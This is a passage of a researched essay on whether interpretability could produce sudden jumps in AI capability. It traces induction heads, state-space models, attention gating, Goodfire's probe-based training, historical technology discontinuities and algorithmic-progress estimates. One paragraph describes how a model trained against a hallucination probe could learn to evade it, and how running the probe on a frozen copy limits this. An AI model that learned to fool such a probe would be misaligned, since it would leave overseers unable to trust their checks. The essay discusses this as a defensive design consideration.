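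Enlarging the image by copying pixels, and then applying an ordinary convolution, removed the patterns. Standard software already included both steps, so anyone could adopt the fix immediately. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah reported cleaner pictures but no benchmark score. Olah found it striking that the success was mostly a matter of getting models to do what people intend.

This example provides little evidence about what reading a network's learned algorithm can achieve. The patterns appeared in pictures from untrained networks with random weights, so they came from the architecture that people had written. Interpretability helped indirectly. Researchers who generate pictures of what a neuron responds to had been fighting similar noise, because computing the gradients of an ordinary convolution involves the same painting operation. The fix would probably have been found soon anyway, since roughly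 similar methods already worked well for sharpening low-resolution images.

### Induction heads

The case that worried safety researchers in 2023 began with a circuit in language models. Suppose a passage contains the words "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. One attention head adds to each word a record of the word before it, so "Curie" is marked as following "Marie". At the second "Marie", a head in a later layer attends to the word with that record, "Curie", and makes it more likely as the next word. This later head, called the induction head, works for any pair of tokens, even a random pair that never occurred in training.

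*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most of a model's in-context learning, meaning its ability to predict text better when it has more preceding text to draw on. The team studied 34 Transformers throughout training and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period when in-context learning improved sharply. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability. This is strong causal evidence for small models made only of attention layers, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlations, which the team said other factors might explain.

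Nobody can make a better model directly from this finding, because Transformers already learn induction heads without help. But it became useful to people trying to replace attention.

### From a circuit to an architecture

Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so its cost grows with the square of the length of the text. A state-space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size:

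xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at step i, xᵢ is the summary, yᵢ is the output, and A, B, C and D are learned in training. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the input, but in 2022 such models were clearly worse than Transformers at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why by testing the models on two toy tasks that, according to Olsson and colleagues, underlie most in-context learning. In the induction task, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads a list of key-value pairs, such as *a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1*, then a key, such as *a*, and has to give the matching value, in this case 2.

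The existing state-space models did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering the token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed a layer, H3, to supply both:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input, SSM_shift and SSM_diag are two state-space models, and ⊙ means multiplying corresponding numbers. In the example, the shift model briefly holds the a that came before 2, so the first multiplication passes the 2 to the diagonal model, which stores it for the rest of the sequence. When a appears again, the second multiplication outputs the 2. The shift model does much the same job as the first head in the induction circuit.

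The table shows percentage scores on the toy tasks and the perplexity (lower is better) of models with about 125 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens of web text.

| Layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (earlier state-space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
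| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

H3, a layer built to pass two toy tests, reduced the gap with the Transformer from 3.4 points of perplexity to 0.4 when used on its own. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest beat the Transformer by one point.

The last column gives a reason to give interpretability less credit for that result. Gated State Spaces had failed the induction task almost completely, but once it also had two attention layers, its perplexity was within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid's. The ability H3 was designed to supply improved perplexity by three points in a model without attention but hardly at all in one with two attention layers, presumably because those layers can handle most of the recall. The toy tasks are also an imperfect guide to language performance, since Gated State Spaces scored lower than S4D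 on both and still had better perplexity.

The hybrid kept its advantage as far as the team tested it. At 2.7 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a large public collection of text, against 5.7 for a Transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter version produced text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer when the prompt was long. That speed came from the fixed-size summary, not from induction heads, and any state-space model could provide it.

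Interpretability therefore made a real but narrow contribution to H3. The work of Olsson and colleagues gave Fu and colleagues a reason to believe that failing these particular tasks mattered. This is Hobbhahn and Chan's second route, and it took only nine months, from March to December 2022. Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall task itself to a 2016 paper on "fast weights", an older idea for giving networks short-term memory, and say that the layer was loosely inspired by linear attention, an approximation of attention that needs less computation.

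### Hyena and Mamba

Two months later, many of the same people published a successor. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and made the tasks harder in stages, for example by enlarging the vocabulary, to see which designs broke first. From the results they drew up three properties of attention that seemed to matter:

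- What it does to the input depends on the input itself.
- It can relate any two positions in a text.
- Its number of parameters doesn't grow with the length of the text.

Hyena gets all three by alternating long convolutions, which mix information across the whole text, with multiplications by the input. H3 is the special case with two rounds. Poli and colleagues write in their acknowledgements, quoted in *Interpretability externalities case study*, that the work would not have been possible without research on the mechanisms of Transformers.

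With 335 million parameters and texts of about 2,000 tokens, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20 per cent less training compute. This is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25×, or a little over one month of progress at the historical rate of tenfold a year. Hyena's speed on long texts attracted more attention. At 64,000 tokens, the Hyena operator ran 100 times as fast as highly optimized attention, but at 8,000 tokens it was only twice as fast. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation attention needs but only slightly more than doubles Hyena's. The gain therefore depends almost entirely on text length, and a developer who trains mostly on short texts would get the 20 per cent saving rather than the larger speedups.

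The next step was *Mamba* (2023), by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, a co-author of both earlier papers. The paper explains that H3 and its relatives treat every token by the same fixed rule, so they can't retain or ignore a token based on its content. It illustrates the problem with two toy tasks, one of which is induction. In Mamba, B, C and the size of the update depend on the current token, which lets the model keep a name and ignore a filler word. After training on short sequences, it solved the induction task on sequences of more than a million tokens.

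Mamba was also a better language model. With three billion parameters, it matched Transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast. If training compute is proportional to size for the same amount of text, matching a model twice as large is a gain of about 2× in compute efficiency, or nearly four months of progress. Part of that gain may be due to the choice of baseline, which was Pythia, a family of open research models. Mamba also did well against a stronger, more modern Transformer recipe, but Gu and Dao made that comparison only up to about one billion parameters.

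The link to interpretability is already weak here. Gu and Dao call the selection mechanism "quite natural" and note that earlier researchers had tried special cases of it. Others had avoided it because it rules out the fast convolutions that made state-space models practical to train. Mamba's main technical advance was an algorithm that makes training fast without those convolutions by keeping the summary in the fastest part of a chip's memory. Anyone who had solved that problem would have had a strong reason to try selection, even without a theory of induction heads.

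According to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), H3 was the last and most successful attempt to make a model respond to content while using a fixed rule, and selection replaced its mechanism a year later. Associative recall remained in use as a test. *Zoology* (2023), published in the same month as Mamba, uses it to study efficient models and proves that a convolution can solve it if the model first computes from the input how far apart the keys and their repeats are.

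### Hybrids at scale

Developers took longer to adopt these ideas in large models. AI21 Labs released Jamba, a large open-weight hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, in March 2024, two years after the paper on induction heads. By 2025 several companies were releasing open-weight models that mixed a few attention layers with many layers that need less computation. Nvidia's Nemotron models combine attention with Mamba layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses ordinary attention in one layer out of four, and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, uses the same ratio.

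In the last two models, the layers that need less computation use a design called DeltaNet. It keeps a memory of fixed size, and when it stores a new value under a key, it first removes the old one. This is close to a machine for associative recall and so resembles an induction head, but the update rule appeared in a 2021 paper on fast weights, a year before Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads. That paper belongs to the same tradition as the 2016 paper from which Fu and colleagues took their test. Interpretability probably drew more people to the right problem and helped them compare solutions, but the main ideas came from elsewhere, and the rising cost of processing long texts would have pushed companies towards hybrids anyway.

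### Attention heads with nothing to do

A second line of research started from the odd fact that many Transformers give a large share of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. The same models contain outliers, a few internal values far larger than the rest. Outliers make it harder to save memory by storing numbers with few digits, because one huge value forces the others onto too coarse a scale.

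The explanation lies in the formula for attention. A head gives each earlier token j a score sⱼ and turns the scores into weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢ)

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, even when the text contains nothing relevant to that head. A head that detects opening brackets, for example, must still distribute its weight across a text without brackets. It learns to put nearly all of the weight on a token that contributes almost nothing, and producing such lopsided weights takes extreme internal values. In 2023, researchers at Qualcomm made this argument and proposed giving each head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input and multiplies the head's output. When the head has nothing useful to add, the gate can reduce its output to almost nothing.

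Alibaba's Qwen team studied gates at much larger scale in 2025. A gate placed directly after the attention step improved perplexity and test scores modestly, made training more stable, and largely removed both the sinks and the outliers. The team put it into Qwen3-Next the same year. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, use another solution to the same problem. They add a learned constant b to the sum:

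wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(sᵢ))

If all the scores are well below b, the weights add up to nearly zero, so the head can avoid attending to any token.

This is the best example of the first route, because researchers found a wasteful behavior in trained networks, worked out its cause, and changed the architecture to remove it. The change took only about two years to reach models from major developers. But trial and error could soon have found the same fix. Gates are among the oldest devices in the field and have been used in LSTMs since the 1990s. The Qwen team arrived at its version by comparing about 30 variants and keeping the one that scored best, and a team that had never heard of attention sinks could have run the same comparison. The analysis added an explanation of why that variant scored best, which should help developers judge whether it will keep working in larger models.

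In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts lists the study of sinks and outliers among the informal analyses that have improved models. Potts also mentions a parallel finding that adding spare "register" tokens improved Transformers that process images.

### Goodfire and training by feature

All the gains so far came from people who learned something about networks and then changed an architecture. Goodfire, which published Bushnaq's recent work, wants to use interpretability during training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls current training "guess-and-check". The company's alternative, "intentional design", is to look at what each example would teach the model and accept only the wanted part. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial reason to present the prospects favourably.

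The essay illustrates this with a text that solves simple sums in the style of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a tool that splits the model's internal activity into labelled features, and scores each feature f by how strongly the example would push on it:

score(f) = average over tokens of [activity of f × (direction of f · gradient)]

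The dot product measures how far the gradient, the change that training would make, points along the feature's direction. High scores for "pirate speech" and "addition" show that training on the example would strengthen both. Deleting the pirate part of the update doesn't work, because the model still learns pirate speech by representing it another way. Goodfire reports that it has algorithms that avoid this problem, but so far it can shape only fairly simple behaviours.

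Goodfire's main published result concerns hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad and colleagues, February 2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a statement is a hallucination. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for text that the probe rates as unlikely to be hallucinated.

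A model trained this way could learn to evade the probe. If the probe ran on the model being trained, the model could keep making false statements and change its internal activity so that the probe no longer flagged them. Goodfire therefore runs the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as the copy reads the new model's text. Training doesn't change the copy, so the new model can get a better reward only by writing something different, though it could still learn to write falsehoods that the probe doesn't detect in the copy. According to the essay, this works well, holds up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and leaves the probe able to detect hallucinations in the new model as well.

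Goodfire's method is an advance on the third route because it uses a description of a model's learned concepts in the training itself, which neither H3 nor the gates did. It makes models more reliable but doesn't reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Developers can also get the reward by having another model check each statement against reliable sources. A probe is much cheaper to run than a second model with a search engine, so Goodfire's main advantage may be its lower cost.

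Goodfire's programme is a poor fit for the scenario of a sudden leap. The company says it doesn't want to write networks by hand. It is aiming for the wide range of options between accepting whatever training produces and knowing how to write the program oneself. It expects each improvement in its tools to improve training, with no "discontinuous leap in capability" needed before the tools are useful. Goodfire does compare the change to the step from selective breeding to genetic engineering, and it expects to get much more out of its compute. If that happened across all of post-training, the total gain could be large, but it would come in stages, and Goodfire's customers and readers would see most of them.

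### The dispute over the record

In October 2024, during a forum debate about why so many safety researchers work on interpretability, one participant wrote that nobody had yet used it to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities, meaning one that would not have happened anyway. The same person advised against treating a paper that introduces a technique as evidence that the technique is good, and assumed that more efficient replacements for attention would disappoint until someone proved otherwise.

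A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* had made a similar point about H3. Researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but as far as the commenter knew, none of those advances had contributed to the best models or persisted as models grew. The commenter cited the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods with human knowledge built in. Structural changes that last are rare. When somebody asked for examples besides attention, the answer was residual connections, better ways to encode a token's position, and layer normalization.

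That assessment is now partly out of date. Large models from major developers use hybrids and gated attention, so some work connected with interpretability has persisted at scale. The assessment's conclusion about major counterfactual contributions still holds, at least for published work. For the hybrids, interpretability helped researchers choose the tests. For gated attention, it explained a change that comparing variants would have found anyway. Even if interpretability got all the credit for Mamba, that would amount to less than four months of progress.

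The published record may also be incomplete. In the 2024 debate, another participant asked the sceptic how sure anyone could be that they would hear about a gain that interpretability had contributed to. Leading companies employ some of the strongest interpretability teams, but since about 2023 they have described little of how they train their best models. OpenAI's change to attention is public only because gpt-oss is an open-weight model. A secret gain would have to be modest or recent, though, because researchers move between companies and rivals watch one another's results closely.

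Another objection is that the sceptics look for the wrong kind of influence. One participant argued that Olah's work had shaped how a great many people think about neural networks, and compared it to a good linear algebra textbook, which surely improves research even though no one can point to a result that depends on it. The sceptic doubted that the most useful intuitions had come from interpretability and asked for an example. Such diffuse influence is nearly impossible to measure. Like the indirect path Nanda expects for his own work, it is also very unlikely to cause a sudden jump in capability.

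Some of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. Potts, who considers its record strong, includes any careful study of how networks learn and behave. His examples include Zeiler and Fergus's network, H3, and the work that gave language models better ways to encode position, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. On that definition, interpretability has contributed to most of the advances in the field. But the worry about a sudden leap concerns a narrower kind of research, which tries to recover the algorithms that training leaves in the weights. Of the cases here, only induction heads clearly belong to that research, and their effect on the best models has been slight.

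### Weak tools, or a weak connection

Hobbhahn and Chan don't find the thin record reassuring, since they think interpretability will do more for capabilities as it gets better at making AI safe. Both depend on the quality of the insights. If they're right, the lack of advances may only show that interpretability is still too far behind the best models to be useful, which could change once it catches up. Nanda similarly comments in their post that the field had had little impact on either capabilities or alignment, mostly because people weren't very good at it yet.

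The record on safety supports them. Potts, an interpretability enthusiast, wrote in August 2025 that he still had no safety success story to offer. His example was the version of GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by ordinary analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as is publicly known, studying the model's internals played no part. Interpretability has done little for either safety or capabilities, so weak tools are a plausible explanation for both results. If it had transformed safety while doing nothing for capabilities, there would be reason to think the two were separate.

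Weak tools could explain this record, but the record would look much the same if understanding networks were a poor way to improve them because trial and error finds improvements sooner. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely in 2022 has learned little since about which is right. Their predictions differ only about what happens as the tools improve, and the tools have improved. In 2022, interpretability gave researchers a reason to run a test. By 2026, Goodfire was using a model's internal features to decide what to reward. Hobbhahn and Chan's view predicts this change, and also the kind of benefit it brings, since fewer hallucinations make a model both safer and more useful.

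## Whether technologies and AI algorithms have advanced in jumps

Researchers' attempts to improve AI by looking inside it are too recent to show whether doing so could cause a jump in capability. The history of technology in general is much longer, and it shows how often progress has jumped and how often new theory was responsible.

### A century of progress at once

The research group AI Impacts spent years looking for jumps in technological progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the strength of chess programs. An event counted as a large, robust discontinuity if it clearly added more progress than the earlier trend would have brought in a century. Ten events met this standard. Five more clearly added between ten and a hundred years of progress, and 48 others departed from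 trends that were too unclear for the departure to mean much.

On average, a trend had one of the large jumps about once every thousand years, or about a 1 per cent chance per decade. That is probably too high for a typical technology, because AI Impacts picked many trends where somebody suspected a jump. But most of the jumps came after 1800, so the modern rate may be higher. Jumps were also much more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. Neither of the two AI trends had a substantial jump. Krizhevsky's 2012 image network was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of trend stands out.

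Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of new theory causing a jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, an increase that would have taken more than 5,000 years at the earlier pace. Less than seven years before, physicists had discovered fission, which releases energy from atomic nuclei instead of chemical bonds. But the theory alone wasn't enough to cause the jump. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so nobody could start with a tiny bomb and gradually make it more powerful.

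The size of the leap also depends on the measure. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons had no clear advantage over ordinary explosives in power per dollar, let alone a sudden one, though its cost estimates are very uncertain. Effective compute is more like power per dollar than power per kilogram, because it concerns how much performance a developer gets for a given expense.

Theory had a less certain role in two other large jumps. The designers of the George Washington Bridge used a new theory of suspension bridges and left out the usual trusses, but Grace isn't sure why its span was so much longer than earlier ones. The temperature at which materials can superconduct, or carry current without resistance, jumped even though physicists took the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature,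 and a year later a related one did so above 90 kelvin. Most of the other seven jumps owed more to money, ambition or a threshold than to new science.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how a threshold can hide progress. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. That first flight was about four times as fast as the best liners. Hand-written replacements for neural networks could also produce a sudden jump if nobody could use them until they did the whole job. People who followed their progress would see the jump coming, as people who followed aircraft could have in 1919.

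AI advances too fast for the hundred-year standard. At the historical rate, a hundred years of progress would require effective compute to grow by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. The atomic bomb was about 2,250 times as powerful as the best chemical explosives, but a gain of that size in effective compute would equal only 3.4 years of AI progress.

Algorithms are easier to change than bridges or bombs, and some have improved very quickly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several cases. Software for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. From about 2001 to 2020, better algorithms made it only another nine times faster. A survey of over 100 families of algorithms found that many had stagnated while others had improved enormously, so long quiet periods and bursts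 of progress are both normal.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The same paper is the source of the estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient. Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 models on standard texts and fitted an equation in which a given network and a given amount of data become more useful every year:

L = P / (N · e^(aY))^α + Q / (D · e^(bY))^β

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, and Y is the number of years since a starting date. The fit determines the rates a and b, which measure algorithmic progress, and the other constants. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

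People usually quote the 22,000× gain for 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues derive it for 2014 to 2023, which makes it about 3× a year instead of 2.5×. The figure is an extrapolation, and they found no gain of even 10,000× in their data. Their equation also assumes smooth progress, so its smooth curve is not evidence against jumps. When they added a separate term for the Transformer, they estimated its gain at 7.2×, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. A 7.2× gain equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

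The equation also treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories decide how much data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. A company with excellent algorithms may train a good model on relatively little data, which leads the fit to underestimate the effect of data and overestimate the effect of time.

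Ho and colleagues estimated the exponent for data, β, at about 0.04, whereas experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so it could be nine times too high. Because the rate compounds, applying the same correction to the whole estimate would reduce 22,000× over nine years to 22,000^(1/9), or about 3×. Whitfill presents the ninefold figure only as a first estimate. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their dataset. If the companies with the most data also had the best algorithms, the bias would instead make the estimated rate too low.

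In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this criticism potentially devastating. He still thinks efficiency improves severalfold each year, because different methods of estimating it agree on at least that. But all of these methods infer progress from models that companies happened to train, whereas an experiment can change one thing at a time.

### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000× by testing individual inventions. They trained a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

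| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU neurons | 1.17× |
| Different schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05× |

Even these modest figures overstate the combined gain. Multiplying the separate gains from four components predicts a 3.55× improvement, but when the team reverted all four together, the modern version was only 1.33× better. The earlier shortfall, from 21.7× to 7.9×, was for the whole path from the LSTM. The team compares testing one component at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine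 contributes. An engineer who tested ten new insights one at a time could overestimate their combined value in the same way.

Optimizers are a natural place to look for gains from theory, because people write them out in full and can analyse them mathematically. Gundlach and colleagues retested AdamW against SGD, an older and simpler optimizer, at a range of model sizes. AdamW's advantage stayed roughly constant at 1.67×, which is equivalent to less than three months of combined progress. The advantage may be even smaller, since other researchers have found that, with the right settings, SGD nearly matches AdamW. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, reports that a newer optimizer, Muon, was starting to displace AdamW. A small-scale result for Muon would also need retesting in larger models, where its advantage could grow, shrink or stay constant.

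The team then added published estimates for the inventions they could not easily test: better tokenizers (which divide text into tokens), better data, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The total was still only about 76×, roughly 290 times too small.

Other evidence also suggests that ordinary improvements to model design have been modest. Patel and Han found that model recipes became about 1.24× more efficient a year from 2019 to 2025. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that the total gain since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the correct settings for it, is less than 10×, or about 1.3× a year. He checks this against nanochat, a model that matches GPT-2 and cost $73 to train, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might come from cheaper hardware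 (6×), better data (8×), better learning algorithms (5×) and code tuned to the machine (2.5×).

### How one discovery produces years of progress

Most of the missing factor seems to come from a single invention whose value grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They then fitted a power law to the reducible loss R for each:

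R = k · C^(−α)

C is training compute, and a larger α means the loss falls faster as compute grows. For the LSTM, k is 39.7 and α is 0.067. For a Transformer of roughly the 2017 design, k is 74.9 and α is 0.089.

Suppose a Transformer trained with compute C matches an LSTM trained with M times as much. Then

39.7 · (M · C)^(−0.067) = 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

and solving for M gives

M ≈ 0.000077 · C^0.33

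Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The table applies the formula to a 2017 Transformer, assuming that its design never improves and that its training compute grows 4.1× per year, as it did for notable models.

| Year | Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Advantage, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 87× |
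| 2019 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.0 × 10²² | 220× |
| 2021 | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10²³ | 550× |
| 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1,400× |

This calculation assumes no discoveries after 2017, yet the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 59 per cent a year. A statistician would find fast, steady algorithmic progress by comparing each year's model with an LSTM, but none by comparing it with the 2017 Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with modern mixture-of-experts models, which improve by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

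Their full reconstruction for 2023 comes to 3,360×. Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer contributes 352×, switching from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling rules contributes 3.7×, and everything else contributes 2.6×. The 1,400× in the table covers both the Transformer and the Chinchilla rules, because it assumes those rules throughout. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the total. The Chinchilla gain also depends on scale, since the two sets of rules do about equally well at 10²⁰ operations and diverge above that.

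All of this relies on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations and the projection goes to 10²², which Epoch AI calls heroic. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two main ideas still accounted for most of it, so their large share of the gain is more certain than the gain's size. The comparison may also understate the LSTM's performance, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well and few have tried as hard with LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Even the central figure leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

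Gundlach and colleagues may nevertheless have underestimated the share due to scale, because they count mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that found gains of 7× at 10²² operations and 20× at 10²⁰, both growing with compute. These estimates differ, but if either is right, mixture-of-experts also became more valuable because developers bought more chips.

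### Big insights or steady scaling

This history supports the view that big insights matter. One change accounts for 72 per cent of the reconstructed gain from about a decade of published changes to language models, and most of the others contributed less than 1.5× each. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on new architectures rather than refinements. If interpretability led someone to an idea as good as the Transformer, that idea would contribute more than dozens of the small engineering gains that sceptics expect.

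The Transformer's history also supports people who expect insights to contribute gradually through ordinary scaling. Most of its value came in the years after it appeared, as budgets grew. Patel and Han argue that better models helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, for example by preventing training from breaking down in very large runs. Such an insight can be essential to progress without producing a visible jump.

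*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. A better algorithm helps only while A is below T. Once A exceeds T, even a thousandfold improvement in A does nothing until someone builds more data centres. The real relationship is surely less strict, since the table of tested components includes gains that seem not to depend on scale. But it shows how a brilliant discovery could have no immediate effect.

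Both sides may underestimate how much the timing of a discovery matters. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2023, the first one trained on a full budget would have brought a gain of about 1,400× at once, or three years of combined progress, compared with 87× in 2017. An algorithmic overhang can therefore build up unnoticed as budgets grow. Small experiments may even hide it, because the LSTM is the better network below about 3 × 10¹² operations if the fitted lines hold at smaller scales.

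Forethought gives a reason to doubt that such an idea could stay hidden for long. As compute grows, the idea's advantage becomes harder to miss. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer would have been obviously better than an LSTM. The largest hidden gains should therefore come from ideas that help only at scales nobody has reached yet, or that are hard to stumble on at any scale. Interpretability might reveal such an idea, for example by explaining why α is larger for some architectures. But neither of the two ideas that dominate the reconstruction came from studying what a trained network had learned.

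Byrnes reads the same history differently. He takes the small gains since 2018 as a sign that people quickly get close to the best a new kind of algorithm can do. He thinks this would also happen with the successor he expects to language models, which would make takeoff sudden. The Chinchilla correction is a partial counterexample, since it came about five years after the Transformer. Byrnes suggests that it took so long because the error mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Neither reason would slow down a method that needed as little compute as he expects.

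### Reasoning models

A recent change in training provides better data for testing whether AI algorithms advance in jumps. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6, while the best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130.0. According to Epoch AI, the leading non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, so the jump was worth about 13 months of progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the earlier pace at about 8 points a year, which would make the jump worth about ten months. This roughly agrees with an estimate, cited by Gundlach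 and colleagues, that reasoning is worth about a 10× increase in pretraining compute. That estimate overstates the saving, because reasoning models cost much more to run.

A jump of about a year is far too small to count as a discontinuity. GPT-4.5, a conventional model, passed o1-mini's score five and a half months later. The larger effect was on the pace of progress. The best scores have risen by 14 points a year since o1. If conventional models had continued from GPT-4.5 at 6 points a year, they would have reached about 145 by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162. The difference is nearly three years of progress at the old rate, and most of it built up after the first reasoning models appeared. Grace noticed something similar in older technologies, where 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply had a discontinuity at the same time as such a change.

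Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Two separate straight lines best described three of the measures, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration focus on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

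The cause is also hard to isolate because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer in the same few months. The April 2024 acceleration came five months before o1, although Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing faster in October. A gradual change over 2024 would fit these dates about as well as a single breakthrough.

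If reasoning training was a breakthrough, it resembles the first Atlantic flight more than the atomic bomb. Nobody needed to understand the networks to use it. It relies on reinforcement learning, which is much older than language models but can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes gives one. Millidge argues that it began to work partly because ordinary training had made models good enough to succeed fairly often. Forethought adds that small models trained this way level off at much lower performance than large ones, and considers it likely, though unproven, that the method depends on scale.

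OpenAI did not keep the advantage for long either. In January 2025, four months after o1-mini came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.7. That was above o1-mini's score and only three points below that of the full o1, which OpenAI had released the month before.

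## What changes when AI systems do the research

People made nearly all the discoveries in that history, and a better model did little to help them make the next discovery. If AI systems do most of the research, a better AI is also a better or cheaper researcher, so one gain can speed up the next. A modest gain from understanding might then eventually lead to a very large one. That depends mainly on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

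### Returns to research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens if AI can do every part of AI research and the stock of chips stops growing. Only software can then improve, including architectures, training methods, data, and the prompts and tools around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, and they improve the software further. This software feedback loop doesn't require a discontinuity, because each cycle can consist of small, ordinary improvements.

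Their toy model starts with one AI that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, two AIs need three months to write the next six, four AIs then need four and a half months to write 18, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, two AIs write the next three in a month and a half, every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Real progress would run into physical limits first.

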